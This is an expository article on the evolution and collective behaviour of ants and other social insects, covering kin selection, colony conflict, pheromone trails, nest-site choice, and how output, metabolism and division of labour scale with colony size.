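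| | Random pairs, $r = 0$ | Related pairs, $r = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Between pairs | +0.375 | +0.5625 |
| Within pairs | −0.625 | −0.3125 |
| Total | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Hamilton's rule gives the same totals. In this example the change is $p(1-p)(rb-c)$, which is $0.25 \times (0-1) = -0.25$ for random pairs and $0.25 \times (2-1) = +0.25$ for related ones. In both calculations, relatedness helps altruism because related animals are more likely to be of the same type, which leaves fewer mixed pairs in which altruists lose out.

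Most biologists regard the two frameworks as formally equivalent in this sense, but some disagreements remain. To make Hamilton's rule hold in general, theorists define $b$ and $c$ as statistical averages over the population, and those averages can change as a gene becomes more common. Critics such as Nowak say that the rule then describes what happened without explaining it. Defenders value having one set of terms for many different models.

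Price's division also has a weakness. A group that happens to contain more fertile animals than another will grow faster even if its members never affect each other, and the equation still counts that as selection between groups.

The equivalence is also easiest to show over a single generation, with a group's success measured by its members' offspring. Over longer periods, colonies produce new colonies and die at different times. Burton Simon and colleagues argue that the two approaches stop being equivalent once a model includes these events, but others dispute this. In practice, evidence that a trait spread by kin selection usually isn't evidence against multilevel selection, or vice versa.

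### Underfed daughters and early helpers

A mother can make staying to help a better option for some of her daughters by underfeeding them. They grow up small and would have trouble breeding on their own, so they lose less by staying. Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider modelled this in *Maternal manipulation of offspring size can trigger the evolution of eusociality in promiscuous species* (2024), and found that helping could evolve even when the mother had several mates.

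In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) objected that the model described a situation that never occurred, since the ancestors of social bees, wasps and ants mated once. The model fixed the number of mates, and the paper presenting it said that single mating would plausibly evolve if that number could change. Boomsma also said that his hypothesis had only concerned permanent castes, which develop before adulthood and never evolved in the sweat bees in the model.

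Boomsma accepts that mothers may manipulate daughters in species whose helpers can still breed, and Nonacs cites strong evidence that mothers do so through feeding in one tropical sweat bee, *Megalopta genalis*. The remaining disagreement is about whether coercion can produce permanently sterile workers, and whether societies with flexible helpers were a step towards them. Boomsma denies both, and a model of sweat bees can't settle either question.

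In *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025) tried to recreate the first stages of worker evolution in a living insect, the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, whose queens and workers look alike. In 2022 they collected 20 nests in Spain, each with a single queen, and split them into three groups. They removed none of the new workers from one group, about 25% from another and about 50% from the third, until the colonies began to produce males and future queens. The removed wasps represented daughters who leave to breed. Twelve nests, four from each group, survived long enough to be useful.

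The number of males and future queens rose linearly with the total number of workers, although Michener had found that output per female falls in larger groups. It rose much faster than linearly with the share of daughters who stayed, because early workers help raise more workers, who help raise still more. With the birth and death rates that Di Pietro and colleagues used, their equations give about 38 living workers when the colony switches to breeding if every daughter stays, about 10 if three-quarters stay and about 3 if half do.

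In their model, helping could therefore spread even if a helper was no better at raising young than a solitary mother. At the birth rate they measured, it spread only when queens mated once. A higher birth rate could in theory make up for a second or third mate, so they consider single mating a great help but not a requirement. The experiment used only twelve nests. *Polistes* wasps have also been eusocial for about 50 million years, so the experiment could only imitate the origin of eusociality, which nobody can observe. The compounding itself seems well founded, because it follows from simple arithmetic once early workers help raise later ones.

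### Conflict inside colonies

Unlike identical copies of an AI model, nestmates have different genes, so selection can favour a worker who breeds at the others' expense. In many ants, bees and wasps, unmated workers can still lay eggs that become males. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son but 1/4 to a son of the queen, so she gains by laying even if the colony loses some of her labour.

When a worker lays eggs, other workers may gain by stopping her. If the queen mated once, a worker's relatedness is 3/8 to her sisters' sons and 1/4 to her brothers, so she does better with nephews. If the queen mated with two males, both figures are 1/4. With more than two, average relatedness to nephews falls below 1/4, and a worker does better to eat her sisters' eggs and let the queen produce the males. Biologists call this policing. Abbot and colleagues list it among the successes of kin selection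 theory, with support from both field comparisons and experiments. Relatedness helps predict where workers police, and policing helps predict how many workers lay eggs.

Closer relatedness among workers can therefore favour one route to sterility and hinder another. According to *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018), single mating favours workers who give up egg-laying voluntarily but discourages policing. If the queen imposes sterility, the number of her mates makes no difference.

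Davies and Gardner responded to a model by Jason Olejarz and colleagues in which voluntary sterility sometimes evolved only when queens mated twice. That model allowed only genes that made every worker carrying them completely sterile. Davies and Gardner added genes with partial effects and ran 500,000 simulated cases, leaving aside those in which a worker's sterility harmed other workers. Sterility could spread only under single mating in about 36,000 cases, and there were no cases in which it could spread only under double mating. In the great majority, the number of mates didn't affect whether sterility could spread at all.

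A worker may refrain from laying eggs because of shared genetic interests or because nestmates destroy her eggs. Colonies whose queens have many mates depend more on nestmates destroying eggs.

Conflict can also arise between parts of the same genome. The red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, has a supergene, a block of more than 500 genes that are inherited together. It comes in an older version, B, and a newer one, b. Colonies with only B have one egg-laying queen, while colonies with b have several. In colonies with several queens, workers carrying b recognize other carriers by scent and kill young queens that lack it. This favours b regardless of how closely the workers are related to the queens they kill.

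The b version also spreads through males. Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues examined males from 40 multi-queen colonies in Georgia (*Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*, 2024). The queens carry one copy of each version, so half of their fertile sons should have b, but more than 83% of the adults did, although they weighed less than males with B. Workers showed no sign of killing B males, and the imbalance was already present in pupae, so it must arise earlier in development.

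Zeng, Eidson and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental bias of body size and caste*, looked for a similar advantage in females. In untreated laboratory colonies, ants with one copy of each version made up about 57% of worker pupae but 73.5% of queen pupae. They were also more common among large workers than small ones. The researchers had suspected that b makes larvae more sensitive to juvenile hormone, which promotes growth. When they fed some colonies a substitute for the hormone, the workers' weight rose about 2.6-fold, but carriers and non-carriers responded alike, and the largest ants in each group were about the same size.

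So b makes a larva more likely to become large without raising the maximum size. Carriers may spend slightly longer growing. In the team's simulations, this extra time was enough to produce the pattern, but nobody has yet observed it in larvae. Favouritism by nurses can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment found the same excess of carriers among queens when none of the nurses had b.

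Young queens with two copies of B are heavier, have more fat and are better at founding a colony alone than queens that carry b. The b version spreads despite these disadvantages, but it can't completely replace B because females with two copies of b grow poorly and almost never become egg-laying queens.

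## How colonies make decisions and solve problems

An ant colony has to act together on some matters, even if its members conflict over breeding. Foragers have to bring enough nestmates to food, and when the nest breaks, everyone has to move to the same new one. Biologists have worked out in detail two of the ways colonies do this without a leader. Many species lay scent trails to food, and small ants of the genus *Temnothorax* choose a nest through a system of recruiting and counting.

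Scent trails are an example of stigmergy, or coordination through traces that animals leave in their environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build by adding to walls that other termites have begun.

### Scent trails

An ant walking to or from food marks the ground with tiny amounts of a pheromone, a chemical signal. Other ants tend to follow the scent and add their own, so a busy route attracts more ants. The scent evaporates, so a route fades once ants stop using it.

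In the classic experiments, a Belgian group put a forked bridge between a nest of Argentine ants and some food. Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, used two branches of equal length. The ants took both at first, then settled on one. von Thienen (2016), in *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants*, reports that in 23 of 26 trials, more than 80% of the ants took the same branch. They favored one branch in 10 of those trials and the other in 13, so chance seems to have decided which.

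In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) gave ants a bridge to food with one branch twice as long as the other. More than 80% of the ants took the short branch in 13 of 14 trials, and the long branch never won by that margin. The ants can settle on the short branch without measuring either one. Those that happen to take it reach the food first, and when they turn back, the food end of the long branch has no scent on it yet. They therefore tend to return the same way, which adds more scent to the short branch before the other ants have arrived.

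The Belgian group described an ant's choice at the fork with a formula. If $L$ and $R$ are the amounts of scent on the left and right branches, the probability that she goes left is

$$P_L = \frac{(k+L)^b}{(k+L)^b + (k+R)^b}$$

The constant $k$ sets how much scent it takes before the ants' choice is clearly non-random, and the exponent $b$ sets how strongly they favour the branch with more scent. The group's simulations used $k = 20$ and $b = 2$.

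Suppose each ant leaves one unit of scent and, by chance, 12 of the first 20 ants go left. The probability that the next ant goes left is then

$$\frac{32^2}{32^2 + 28^2} = \frac{1024}{1808} \approx 57\%$$

If the next 100 ants split 57 to 43, there are 69 units on the left and 51 on the right, and the probability of an ant choosing the left branch rises to 61%. Another 100 ants raise it to 65%, and 100 more to 69%. A chance difference among the first 20 ants thus gradually becomes the colony's choice. With an exponent of 1, the probability would start at 53% and on average stay there, so the colony would usually keep using both branches.

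Evaporation slows this down. If half the scent on each branch evaporated when the branches had 69 and 51 units, the ratio between them would stay the same, but the probability of going left would fall from 61% to 59%, because $k$ matters more when the scent is faint. If no ants renewed the scent, the probability would drift back to 50%.

Researchers fitted this formula to what whole colonies did, but many of them also took it as a description of single ants. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, checked. They filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena, estimated the scent at each spot from the number of ants that had already passed, and compared it with how the ants turned in some 600,000 tracked movements. An ant's average turn was proportional to

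$$\frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are now the scent just ahead of her on each side. She turns as sharply for 6 units against 4 as for 60 against 40. Even with all the scent on one side, the average turn was only about 35 degrees, and random variation in the turns was about as large.

So single ants respond in proportion to the difference, which seems to correspond to an exponent of 1, while colonies behave as if the exponent were 2. Perna and colleagues attribute this gap to the ants' walk up to the fork. An ant's many small turns towards the stronger side add up, while her random errors partly cancel out, so a slight difference in scent can strongly affect which branch she reaches. In their simulation of a bridge, about 70% of the ants ended up on one branch. Real ants showed a stronger preference, but the team had measured ants in an open arena, and ants on a bridge also follow its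 edges.

von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015), in *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema humile using psychophysical theory*, put measured responses to scent into the Belgian model. With these values the original formula no longer reproduced the bridge experiments, but a different response curve, of a kind that psychologists use for human perception, did. The explanation by feedback therefore survives, although the best-known formula for it is only a rough summary.

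### When trails go wrong

The same feedback can keep a colony on a bad route. When Goss and colleagues opened a shorter branch only after the ants had established a trail on a longer one, most ants kept using the longer one in most trials. Under the formula, if the old branch has 200 units of scent and the new one has none, fewer than one ant in a hundred will try the new one. Traffic on the old branch also keeps renewing its scent.

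Colonies can get stuck on poor food in the same way. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* reviews experiments in which colonies had concentrated on one food source and failed to switch when they discovered a better one. A scent that evaporates quickly makes switching easier, but it is less useful for food that lasts or keeps coming back.

Some colonies can change a choice they have already made. For *Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants*, researchers gave two European species a fork with one branch going up and one going down, and the same sugar solution at both ends. The ants preferred the upper branch in about 90% of the experiments. When the researchers opened it 20 minutes after the lower one, the colonies still moved their foragers to it in 72% of cases. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making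 in Ants*, Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) found that crowding at a feeder reduces recruitment in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, so the colony can stay flexible even when its trails are strong. When conditions don't change, crowding also leads the ants to spread evenly over two feeders instead of gathering at one.

Trail following can even kill ants. Army ants are nearly blind and follow one another by scent and touch. If the front of a column runs into its own trail, the ants may start walking in a circle, known as a mill, and every lap makes the scent stronger. In 1921 the American naturalist William Beebe described a mill in what is now Guyana that was about 370 metres around and took each ant two and a half hours to complete. It went on for two days, and many ants died before a few strayed off and broke the circle. Each ant in a mill is doing what normally keeps her with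 the colony, and she cannot tell that she has passed the same place before.

### Choosing a nest

*Temnothorax* ants live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rock. These are fragile, so colonies often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they do it:

1. Scouts go out and search. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it, and if she finds it unsuitable she keeps looking.
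2. If she accepts it, she goes home and leads a single nestmate to it. This is called tandem running, and it is very slow. The follower inspects the site for herself and may then lead others. Ants recruit at a higher rate to better sites, so the number of ants at a good site grows faster.
3. Once a recruiter meets enough nestmates at the new site, she stops leading them one by one and starts carrying them, along with the brood.

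The number that triggers carrying is the quorum. An ant takes about two minutes to judge whether a site has reached it, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*. Carrying is three times as fast as tandem running, as *Migration control* notes, so the colony moves quickly once it has decided. Most of its members take no part in the decision and wait to be carried. *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* reports that only about a third of the workers ever recruit in a given move.

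The size of the quorum affects both how fast and how well a colony chooses. In a simple example with made-up numbers, one scout finds a mediocre site at the start, and another finds a good one 15 minutes later. The number of ants doubles every 20 minutes at the mediocre site and every 10 minutes at the good one.

| Quorum | Mediocre site reaches it after | Good site reaches it after | Colony moves to |
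|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ants | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | Mediocre site |
| 8 ants | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | Good site |

The colony chooses a home 25 minutes sooner with the low quorum, but it chooses the worse one. The high quorum allows enough time for faster recruitment to the better site to make up for its later discovery.

Real colonies adjust this balance to their situation. Pratt and Sumpter, in *A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making*, studied colonies that had lost their nest and colonies that could take their time because their old nest was intact. Both followed the same steps, but the ants searched for sites and accepted them at different rates, which made the colony either faster or more accurate. Colonies can also change the quorum when the move is urgent. A hasty choice need not be final, because a few workers seem to keep looking for a better site, and a colony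 will leave an undamaged nest if they find one.

Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues, in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, see a close parallel between how colonies and primate brains make decisions. When a monkey makes a simple choice, separate groups of neurons build up evidence for each option, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. Raising the threshold makes the choice slower and more accurate, as a larger quorum does for ants. But the parallel applies to only one step in a brain's work. A monkey's brain must first recognize the options, which each ant in a colony does with her own brain.

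None of these steps requires an ant to compare two nests. She only has to decide whether the one she is in is good enough, and the difference in recruitment leads the colony to the better nest. For *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, researchers put radio tags on 752 ants in six colonies and gave each colony one good nest and two poor ones. They looked for ants that had found the good nest, then a poor one, and then visited another nest before the colony reached its quorum. Ants that compare nests should mostly go back to the good one. Of these 20 ants, 11 went back to it and 9 went on to the other poor nest, about what one would expect without comparison.

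Twenty ants are too few to rule out a moderate preference. A result like this would not be very surprising even if 70% of such ants normally returned to the good nest. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* also points out that single ants can compare nests. The experiment and its model still show that a colony can choose well without relying on that ability.

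### Colonies compared with single ants

A *Temnothorax* worker can also choose a nest on her own, so researchers can give a colony and a single ant the same problem. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, offered them either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Single ants chose worse when there were eight, while colonies chose about equally well in both cases. A single ant had to visit many of the nests herself, whereas each ant in a colony visited only a few, and the colony as a whole covered them all.

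Single ants are also vulnerable to decoys. Suppose one nest is darker, which these ants like, and another has a better entrance, so neither is clearly better. Adding a decoy, a third nest that is worse than the dark one in every way, can make single ants more likely to choose the dark nest because it looks good by comparison, even though no ant should want the decoy itself. Colonies don't show this effect, according to the summary of earlier research in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*. This is probably because many ants in a colony know only one of the nests, and an ant that hasn't seen the decoy can't be influenced by it.

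But single ants sometimes choose better than colonies. In 2013, Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues had colonies and single ants choose the better of two nests, and varied how much the nests differed. Colonies were more likely to choose correctly when the difference was small, and single ants were more likely to when it was large.

Feedback explains both halves of the result. When two nests are hard to tell apart, a single ant often misjudges them, but ants recruit slightly faster to the better one, and that small advantage adds up over many ants. When the difference is obvious, an ant that has seen both nests needs little help. A colony can still choose the poor nest if the ants that happen to find it first recruit enough others to commit the colony to it. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* explains that colonies put less effort into comparing their options than single ants do.

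Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, offer a general theory that fits these findings. In their account, a group has more senses, more memory, more processing capacity and more possible actions than any of its members, but it pays for them with the cost of communication and the difficulty of coordinating. One benefit is that errors average out. If $n$ animals judge the same thing and their errors are independent, the variance of the average error is

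$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for one animal. The average of 100 independent judgements is typically off by a tenth as much as a single judgement.

Ants on a trail do not choose independently. Each one follows those before her, so the thousandth ant adds almost no new information about which branch is shorter. *Temnothorax* recruits inspect a nest for themselves before leading others to it, which keeps their judgements partly independent until the colony reaches a quorum. This may be why these colonies do so well on hard choices. They still lose some independence, because the first discoveries affect which nests later ants see.

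### Ants and people with the same puzzle

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people the same task of moving a large T-shaped object through a rectangular space with three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The T fits through only with an indirect series of turns, and most of the obvious moves are wrong.

The ants were longhorn crazy ants, *Paratrechina longicornis*, which are about 3 millimetres long and often carry large prey together. They worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26, with a maze and a T scaled to their size. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the people were volunteers, while the ants tried to carry the T home because they mistook it for food. Some groups of people were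 not allowed to speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their faces, so they could communicate only by pulling on the handles, much as the ants did by pulling on the load.

Large groups of ants did much better than small groups or single ants. Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, estimated the figures from the paper's graphs. Very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it eventually. Among people, about 60% of those working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with only about 17% of the silent groups and about 75% of the groups that could talk.

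Dreyer and colleagues reproduced the ants' performance with a computer model in which no ant knows anything about the puzzle. An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a large group, a newcomer can hardly change that direction, so the load keeps going until it hits a wall and then slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. This resembles the trick of getting through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. In a small group, the load wobbles and goes back into the same dead ends.

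The researchers call the steadiness of a large group a form of short-term memory. It works partly like a memory, because the load keeps its direction even as individual ants come and go. But this steadiness is the same whatever the shape of the maze. CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, an EU report on the team's work, says that ants moving a load through a field of rocks would get stuck in dead ends if they relied on collective motion alone. Individual ants that know the way help free them.

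The silent groups of people failed for a different reason. A few people pulled first, the majority among them set the direction, and the others quickly went along. Dreyer and colleagues think that people backed the move they expected everyone else to choose, which was usually the obvious one. Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing before they moved, but they did only about as well as the average person and worse than the best one, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. These groups were apparently bad at working out which members to listen to.

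People did better than ants on average in this experiment, though reports of it often gave the impression that the ants had won. The only overlap was that the best groups of ants beat the slowest groups of people. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus' *The collective power of ants* that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does. The experiment is good evidence that coordination can make a group of ants far more capable than one ant, but much weaker evidence that it can make them as capable as a person, even in a task that crazy ants are unusually good at.

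### Problems that suit a colony

Colonies do well when the same kind of problem keeps coming up, when each ant can contribute using only what she senses around her, and when results come quickly. Foragers make trip after trip, and each trip adds scent to a route. Ants carrying a load find out within seconds if a wall blocks it. In these conditions a colony can tolerate many small mistakes, because other ants soon correct or outweigh them.

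It is harder for a colony to combine different pieces of knowledge. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that one animal's brain cannot work directly on information in another's, so the animals have to communicate, which takes time and limits how much they can pass on. An ant can judge from a trail roughly how many others have gone that way, and from a quorum how many are at a nest, but she cannot learn why from either. If two scouts each knew one fact, and only the two facts together showed that a nest was dangerous, the colony could not use trails or quorums to work out the danger.

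Researchers also haven't shown that colonies can plan for a situation they haven't met before, though some behaviour looks like planning. Feinerman's team noticed crazy ants picking up bits of gravel from the path ahead of nestmates that were hauling large prey. The clearing helps the carriers, but the ants that do it don't need to foresee that the load will get stuck or know what the clearing is for. In tests with plastic beads in place of the gravel, ants that had never been near the load cleared beads too, and scent marks were enough to trigger clearing even when there was no load.

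Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish between pooling what animals know at the moment and cultural learning, in which knowledge passes from one generation to the next and can improve along the way. Ants do pass on locations and routes. A tandem run teaches the follower where a nest is, and a trail can outlast the trip of the ant that started it. But no ant in these experiments invented a better way of choosing a nest or moving a load and taught it to the others.

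## How colony output changes with colony size

The best evidence now suggests that in species with large colonies, output per worker stays about the same as the colony grows, while energy use per gram of ant falls. If coordination makes ants productive, output per worker should rise with colony size, but for decades biologists believed that it fell.

### Michener's paradox

In 1964 Charles Michener collected published data on nests of 18 species of ants, bees and wasps. He divided each nest's output, usually measured as the number of young in it, by the number of adult females. Larger colonies produced more in total, but less per female in 16 of the 18 species.

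Biologists came to call this Michener's paradox. If a female does best alone or in a small group, natural selection should break up large colonies.

Jeanne, Loope and colleagues (2022) went back to Michener's data in *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera* and found that something other than falling efficiency could explain the decline in every data set. The main problem is that counting the young leaves out much of what a colony produces. A small colony puts nearly everything into new workers, while a mature one may also store food, raise bigger workers and feed winged males and queens. As a red fire ant colony grows, for example, it produces fewer new workers per existing worker, but the total mass of new workers per existing worker doesn't fall.

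Jeanne and his colleagues then combined later studies that avoided most of these problems. They assumed that output $P$ depends on the number of adults $N$ as

$$P = aN^s$$

where $a$ is a constant. If $s$ is 1, output per head is the same at every size, and if $s$ is below 1, it falls as the colony grows. Across 109 data sets from 49 species, $s$ was about 0.95, which was not clearly different from 1. In the groups with large colonies, including ants and honeybees, it was 0.99, with a likely range of 0.89 to 1.10. At the ends of that range, a worker in a colony ten times as large would produce 22% less or 26% more.

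The results for ants slightly favour Michener's pattern, in which larger colonies are less efficient. Of 45 analyses of ants, 27 found no effect of colony size on efficiency, 12 found a fall and 6 found a rise. A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists. *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies* (2024) reports no link between colony size and output per head, but in one group of colonies the experiment had only a 28% chance of detecting a link of the size its designers had in mind. The meta-analysis left out termites.

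Michener's pattern seems to hold in paper wasps that start nests without a swarm of workers, and possibly in sweat bees. Females in these groups can usually still breed, and they compete over who does. Paper wasps of a given rank also tend to work less hard in larger groups, according to *Predictors of nest growth*.

### Why large colonies can still pay

A large group can be the better choice even if each member raises fewer young, because small nests fail more often. Suppose a lone female raises six offspring if her nest survives, but it has a 30% chance of surviving. She can expect 1.8 offspring. If four females share a nest that has a 60% chance of surviving, and each raises four offspring if it does, each can expect 2.4. A biologist who counted young only in surviving nests would conclude that the lone female did better.

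Di Pietro and colleagues re-analysed an earlier experiment on the sweat bee *Halictus scabiosae* and included the nests that failed. Larger colonies stocked their nests with food less efficiently, but the benefit per helper held steady or rose with colony size because helpers also defend the nest.

Large colonies also have a steadier food supply. Suppose each forager finds food on half of all days. A female who forages alone then brings home nothing on the other half. Ten foragers with independent luck all fail on the same day only about once in a thousand days, although their average catch per head is the same. This matters when a day without food does more harm than a day with extra food does good, as when larvae might starve. The advantage shrinks if bad weather stops all the foragers at once.

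Michener's paradox is also less of a puzzle for most ants, because their workers can't leave to found colonies. A colony's success depends on the total number of queens and males it raises, and early helpers increase that number by raising more helpers. Large numbers can also help a colony win fights.

### Energy use

Metabolic rate is the rate at which an animal uses energy. Biologists usually relate it to body mass $M$ with

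$$R = aM^b$$

where the exponent $b$ is mostly between 0.5 and 1 for single animals. An exponent below 1 means that larger animals use less energy per gram. At an exponent of 3/4, an animal ten times as heavy uses

$$10^{3/4} \approx 5.6$$

times as much energy, or 44% less per gram.

Whole colonies follow a similar pattern. In 2010 Chen Hou and colleagues compared colonies of different species and argued that their energy use fits the same theory, which predicts an exponent of about 3/4. In *Allometric scaling of metabolism, growth, and activity*, published the same year, Waters, Holbrook and colleagues tested the idea within one species. They raised 13 colonies of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus* for ten months, put each whole nest in an airtight chamber and measured the carbon dioxide in the air flowing out. The colonies weighed between 0.3 and 2.2 grams, and the exponent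 was 0.75. With so few colonies, the true value could be from about 0.54 to 0.95, but it is very unlikely to be 1.

The team also measured the energy use of groups of 1 to 225 workers taken out of their colonies. The exponent for these groups was 1.01, so ten times as many ants used about ten times as much energy. The energy saving therefore seems to depend on the ants being in a working colony, with a queen, young and food to collect.

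All 13 colonies were the same age, so some might have grown larger because they used less energy per gram. To test this, the researchers removed half the workers and young from some colonies, and energy use per gram rose. A 2022 review, *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals*, cites several such experiments as evidence that colony size itself affects metabolic rate.

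Biologists disagree about why larger colonies use less energy per gram. One common explanation for single animals can't account for it. A body's surface grows more slowly than its volume, which limits how fast it can take in oxygen or lose heat, but each ant added to a colony brings her own surface. Large colonies of some species have a higher proportion of big soldiers, which use less energy per gram than small workers, but Waters and his colleagues found no clear increase in worker size in their larger colonies.

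Idle workers explain part of the energy saving in larger colonies. The researchers tracked more than 1,200 ants on video in eight colonies, and in the larger ones a few ants did much of the moving while most hardly moved at all. But they calculated that differences in movement could account for the whole saving only if running raised an ant's energy use 25-fold, and it raises it only about sixfold.

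*Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* (2024) proposes that contact between ants reduces their activity instead of spreading it, so a larger colony keeps a smaller share of its workers active. The paper's model reproduces this scaling, but nobody has identified what the ants do to calm each other down.

*Divergent evolution of colony-level metabolic scaling in ants* (Pequeno and Glazier, 2025) compared 51 species and found that larger colonies saved less energy in species with workers of different sizes or shapes than in species with uniform workers. Energy use rose with colony mass to the power 0.89 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. One might expect the reverse if larger colonies waste less effort because they divide up the work better, which is another possible explanation for their savings. The exponent also differed with diet, at 0.81 for mainly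 predatory species and 0.69 for mainly plant-feeding ones. A colony ten times as heavy would use 4.9 times the energy with an exponent of 0.69 and 7.8 times with an exponent of 0.89, so no single rule covers all ants. Most of the colonies that researchers have measured had no more than a few hundred ants, and it is unclear whether the pattern extends to colonies of millions.

A colony may use less energy because more of its ants are idle, so lower energy use doesn't necessarily mean higher efficiency. Waters and his colleagues did find that their largest colonies turned about three times as much of their energy into growth as the smallest. But Waters considered this result preliminary because he had not shown that large and small colonies have similar rates of egg-laying and worker survival, or that a colony's metabolic rate stays consistent as it develops.

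### Division of labour

Many biologists credit the success of social insects to division of labour, in which different workers do different jobs. No ant assigns these jobs. The usual explanation is that each worker has a response threshold for each job, which is how strong the signal for that job must be before she is likely to start. In a common version of the model, the probability that she responds to a signal of strength $s$ is

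$$P = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \theta^2}$$

where $\theta$ is her threshold. Suppose hungry larvae give off a signal, and two ants have thresholds of 2 and 8 for feeding them.

1. Nobody feeds the larvae for a while, and the signal rises to 4. The first ant responds with a probability of 80% and the second with a probability of 20%, so the first probably starts feeding.
2. Her work reduces the signal to 2. She is still 50% likely to respond, but the second ant's probability is down to 6%.
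3. The first ant goes on feeding larvae and the second does other things. The first now looks like a specialist, though no ant chose her for the job.
4. If the first ant dies, the signal climbs again. When it reaches 8, the second ant is 50% likely to respond and will probably soon take over.

The model can also explain idle workers. An ant with high thresholds for every job does little while others keep the signals low, but she can step in during an emergency. A large colony can have many such ants in reserve.

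Specialization often increases with colony size. In a small group, all the ants with low thresholds for a job may be busy, so the signal for that job grows stronger until others join in. A large group is more likely to have a low-threshold ant free. Jeanne and his colleagues cite experiments with clonal raider ants in which larger groups divided their work more and neglected fewer jobs. They also describe *Formica cunicularia*, an ant that collects honeydew, the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. In colonies of about 100 workers, each forager collects honeydew and carries it home. In colonies of about 1,000, some foragers collect it, others guard the aphids and others look for new ones. Harrison, Waters and colleagues describe a similar increase in specialization, along with lower energy use per unit of mass, in *Scaling of energetics and division of labor in harvester ants*.

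Ants that specialize in a job aren't necessarily better at it. Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, marked 1,142 ants from 11 colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, whose workers all have much the same build. She filmed them carrying young to a new nest, fetching honey solution, fetching dead flies and collecting sand grains for building, and timed each ant's first two trips. Specialists were no faster than other ants at the first three jobs and were slower at collecting sand.

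The ants differed in speed, with trips carrying young taking from 100 seconds to more than an hour. But the fastest ants didn't do the most work, and ants in large colonies were no faster than ants in small ones. More than half of the workers were never filmed doing any of the four jobs. Dornhaus didn't test brood care or defence, and specialists may have had advantages that trip times don't measure, such as carrying bigger loads.

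Among ants, specialists have been clearly shown to be more efficient only in species whose workers differ greatly in build, according to *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation* (2024). In *Pheidole dentata*, for instance, large workers win more fights than small ones. Specializing can even be a disadvantage, as a study of wasps found (*Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, 2019). But a bumblebee that sticks to one kind of flower handles it faster and makes fewer mistakes.

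Division of labour may help mainly by making it easier for workers to pass things to one another. In the wasp *Polybia occidentalis*, foragers bring water and wood pulp to the nest and hand them to other workers, often after waiting for one to be free. Colonies of about 512 adults needed 57% as much working time for a standard amount of building as colonies of about 32. Wasps in the large colonies spent much less time waiting, and they spent 45% less time on jobs that involved handovers but only 11% less on foraging.

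### Cheaper workers

A colony can also grow larger by using fewer nutrients to build each worker. An ant's cuticle, or outer skeleton, protects her from enemies, infection and drying out, but it takes a lot of nitrogen to build. In *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification in ants*, Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) measured cuticle volume in 880 three-dimensional X-ray scans of insects from 507 species, nearly all of them ants. Their software identified the cuticle in each slice of a scan and calculated its total volume relative to that of the whole body. For 14 specimens, they traced the cuticle by hand as well, and the results matched closely.

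Cuticle made up 6.6% to 35% of a worker's body volume. Species with larger colonies had thinner cuticle, after allowing for body size and how closely the species are related. Colony size explained more of the differences among the 325 species than any other factor tested. Diet came second, with thicker cuticle in predators and fungus farmers, whose food is richer in nitrogen. Leafcutter ants and some army ants have fairly thick cuticle and colonies of millions, so a colony with the right diet can be large and still have well-protected workers.

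Matte and his colleagues found that species with larger colonies have larger workers, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that large colonies evolved by making workers smaller.

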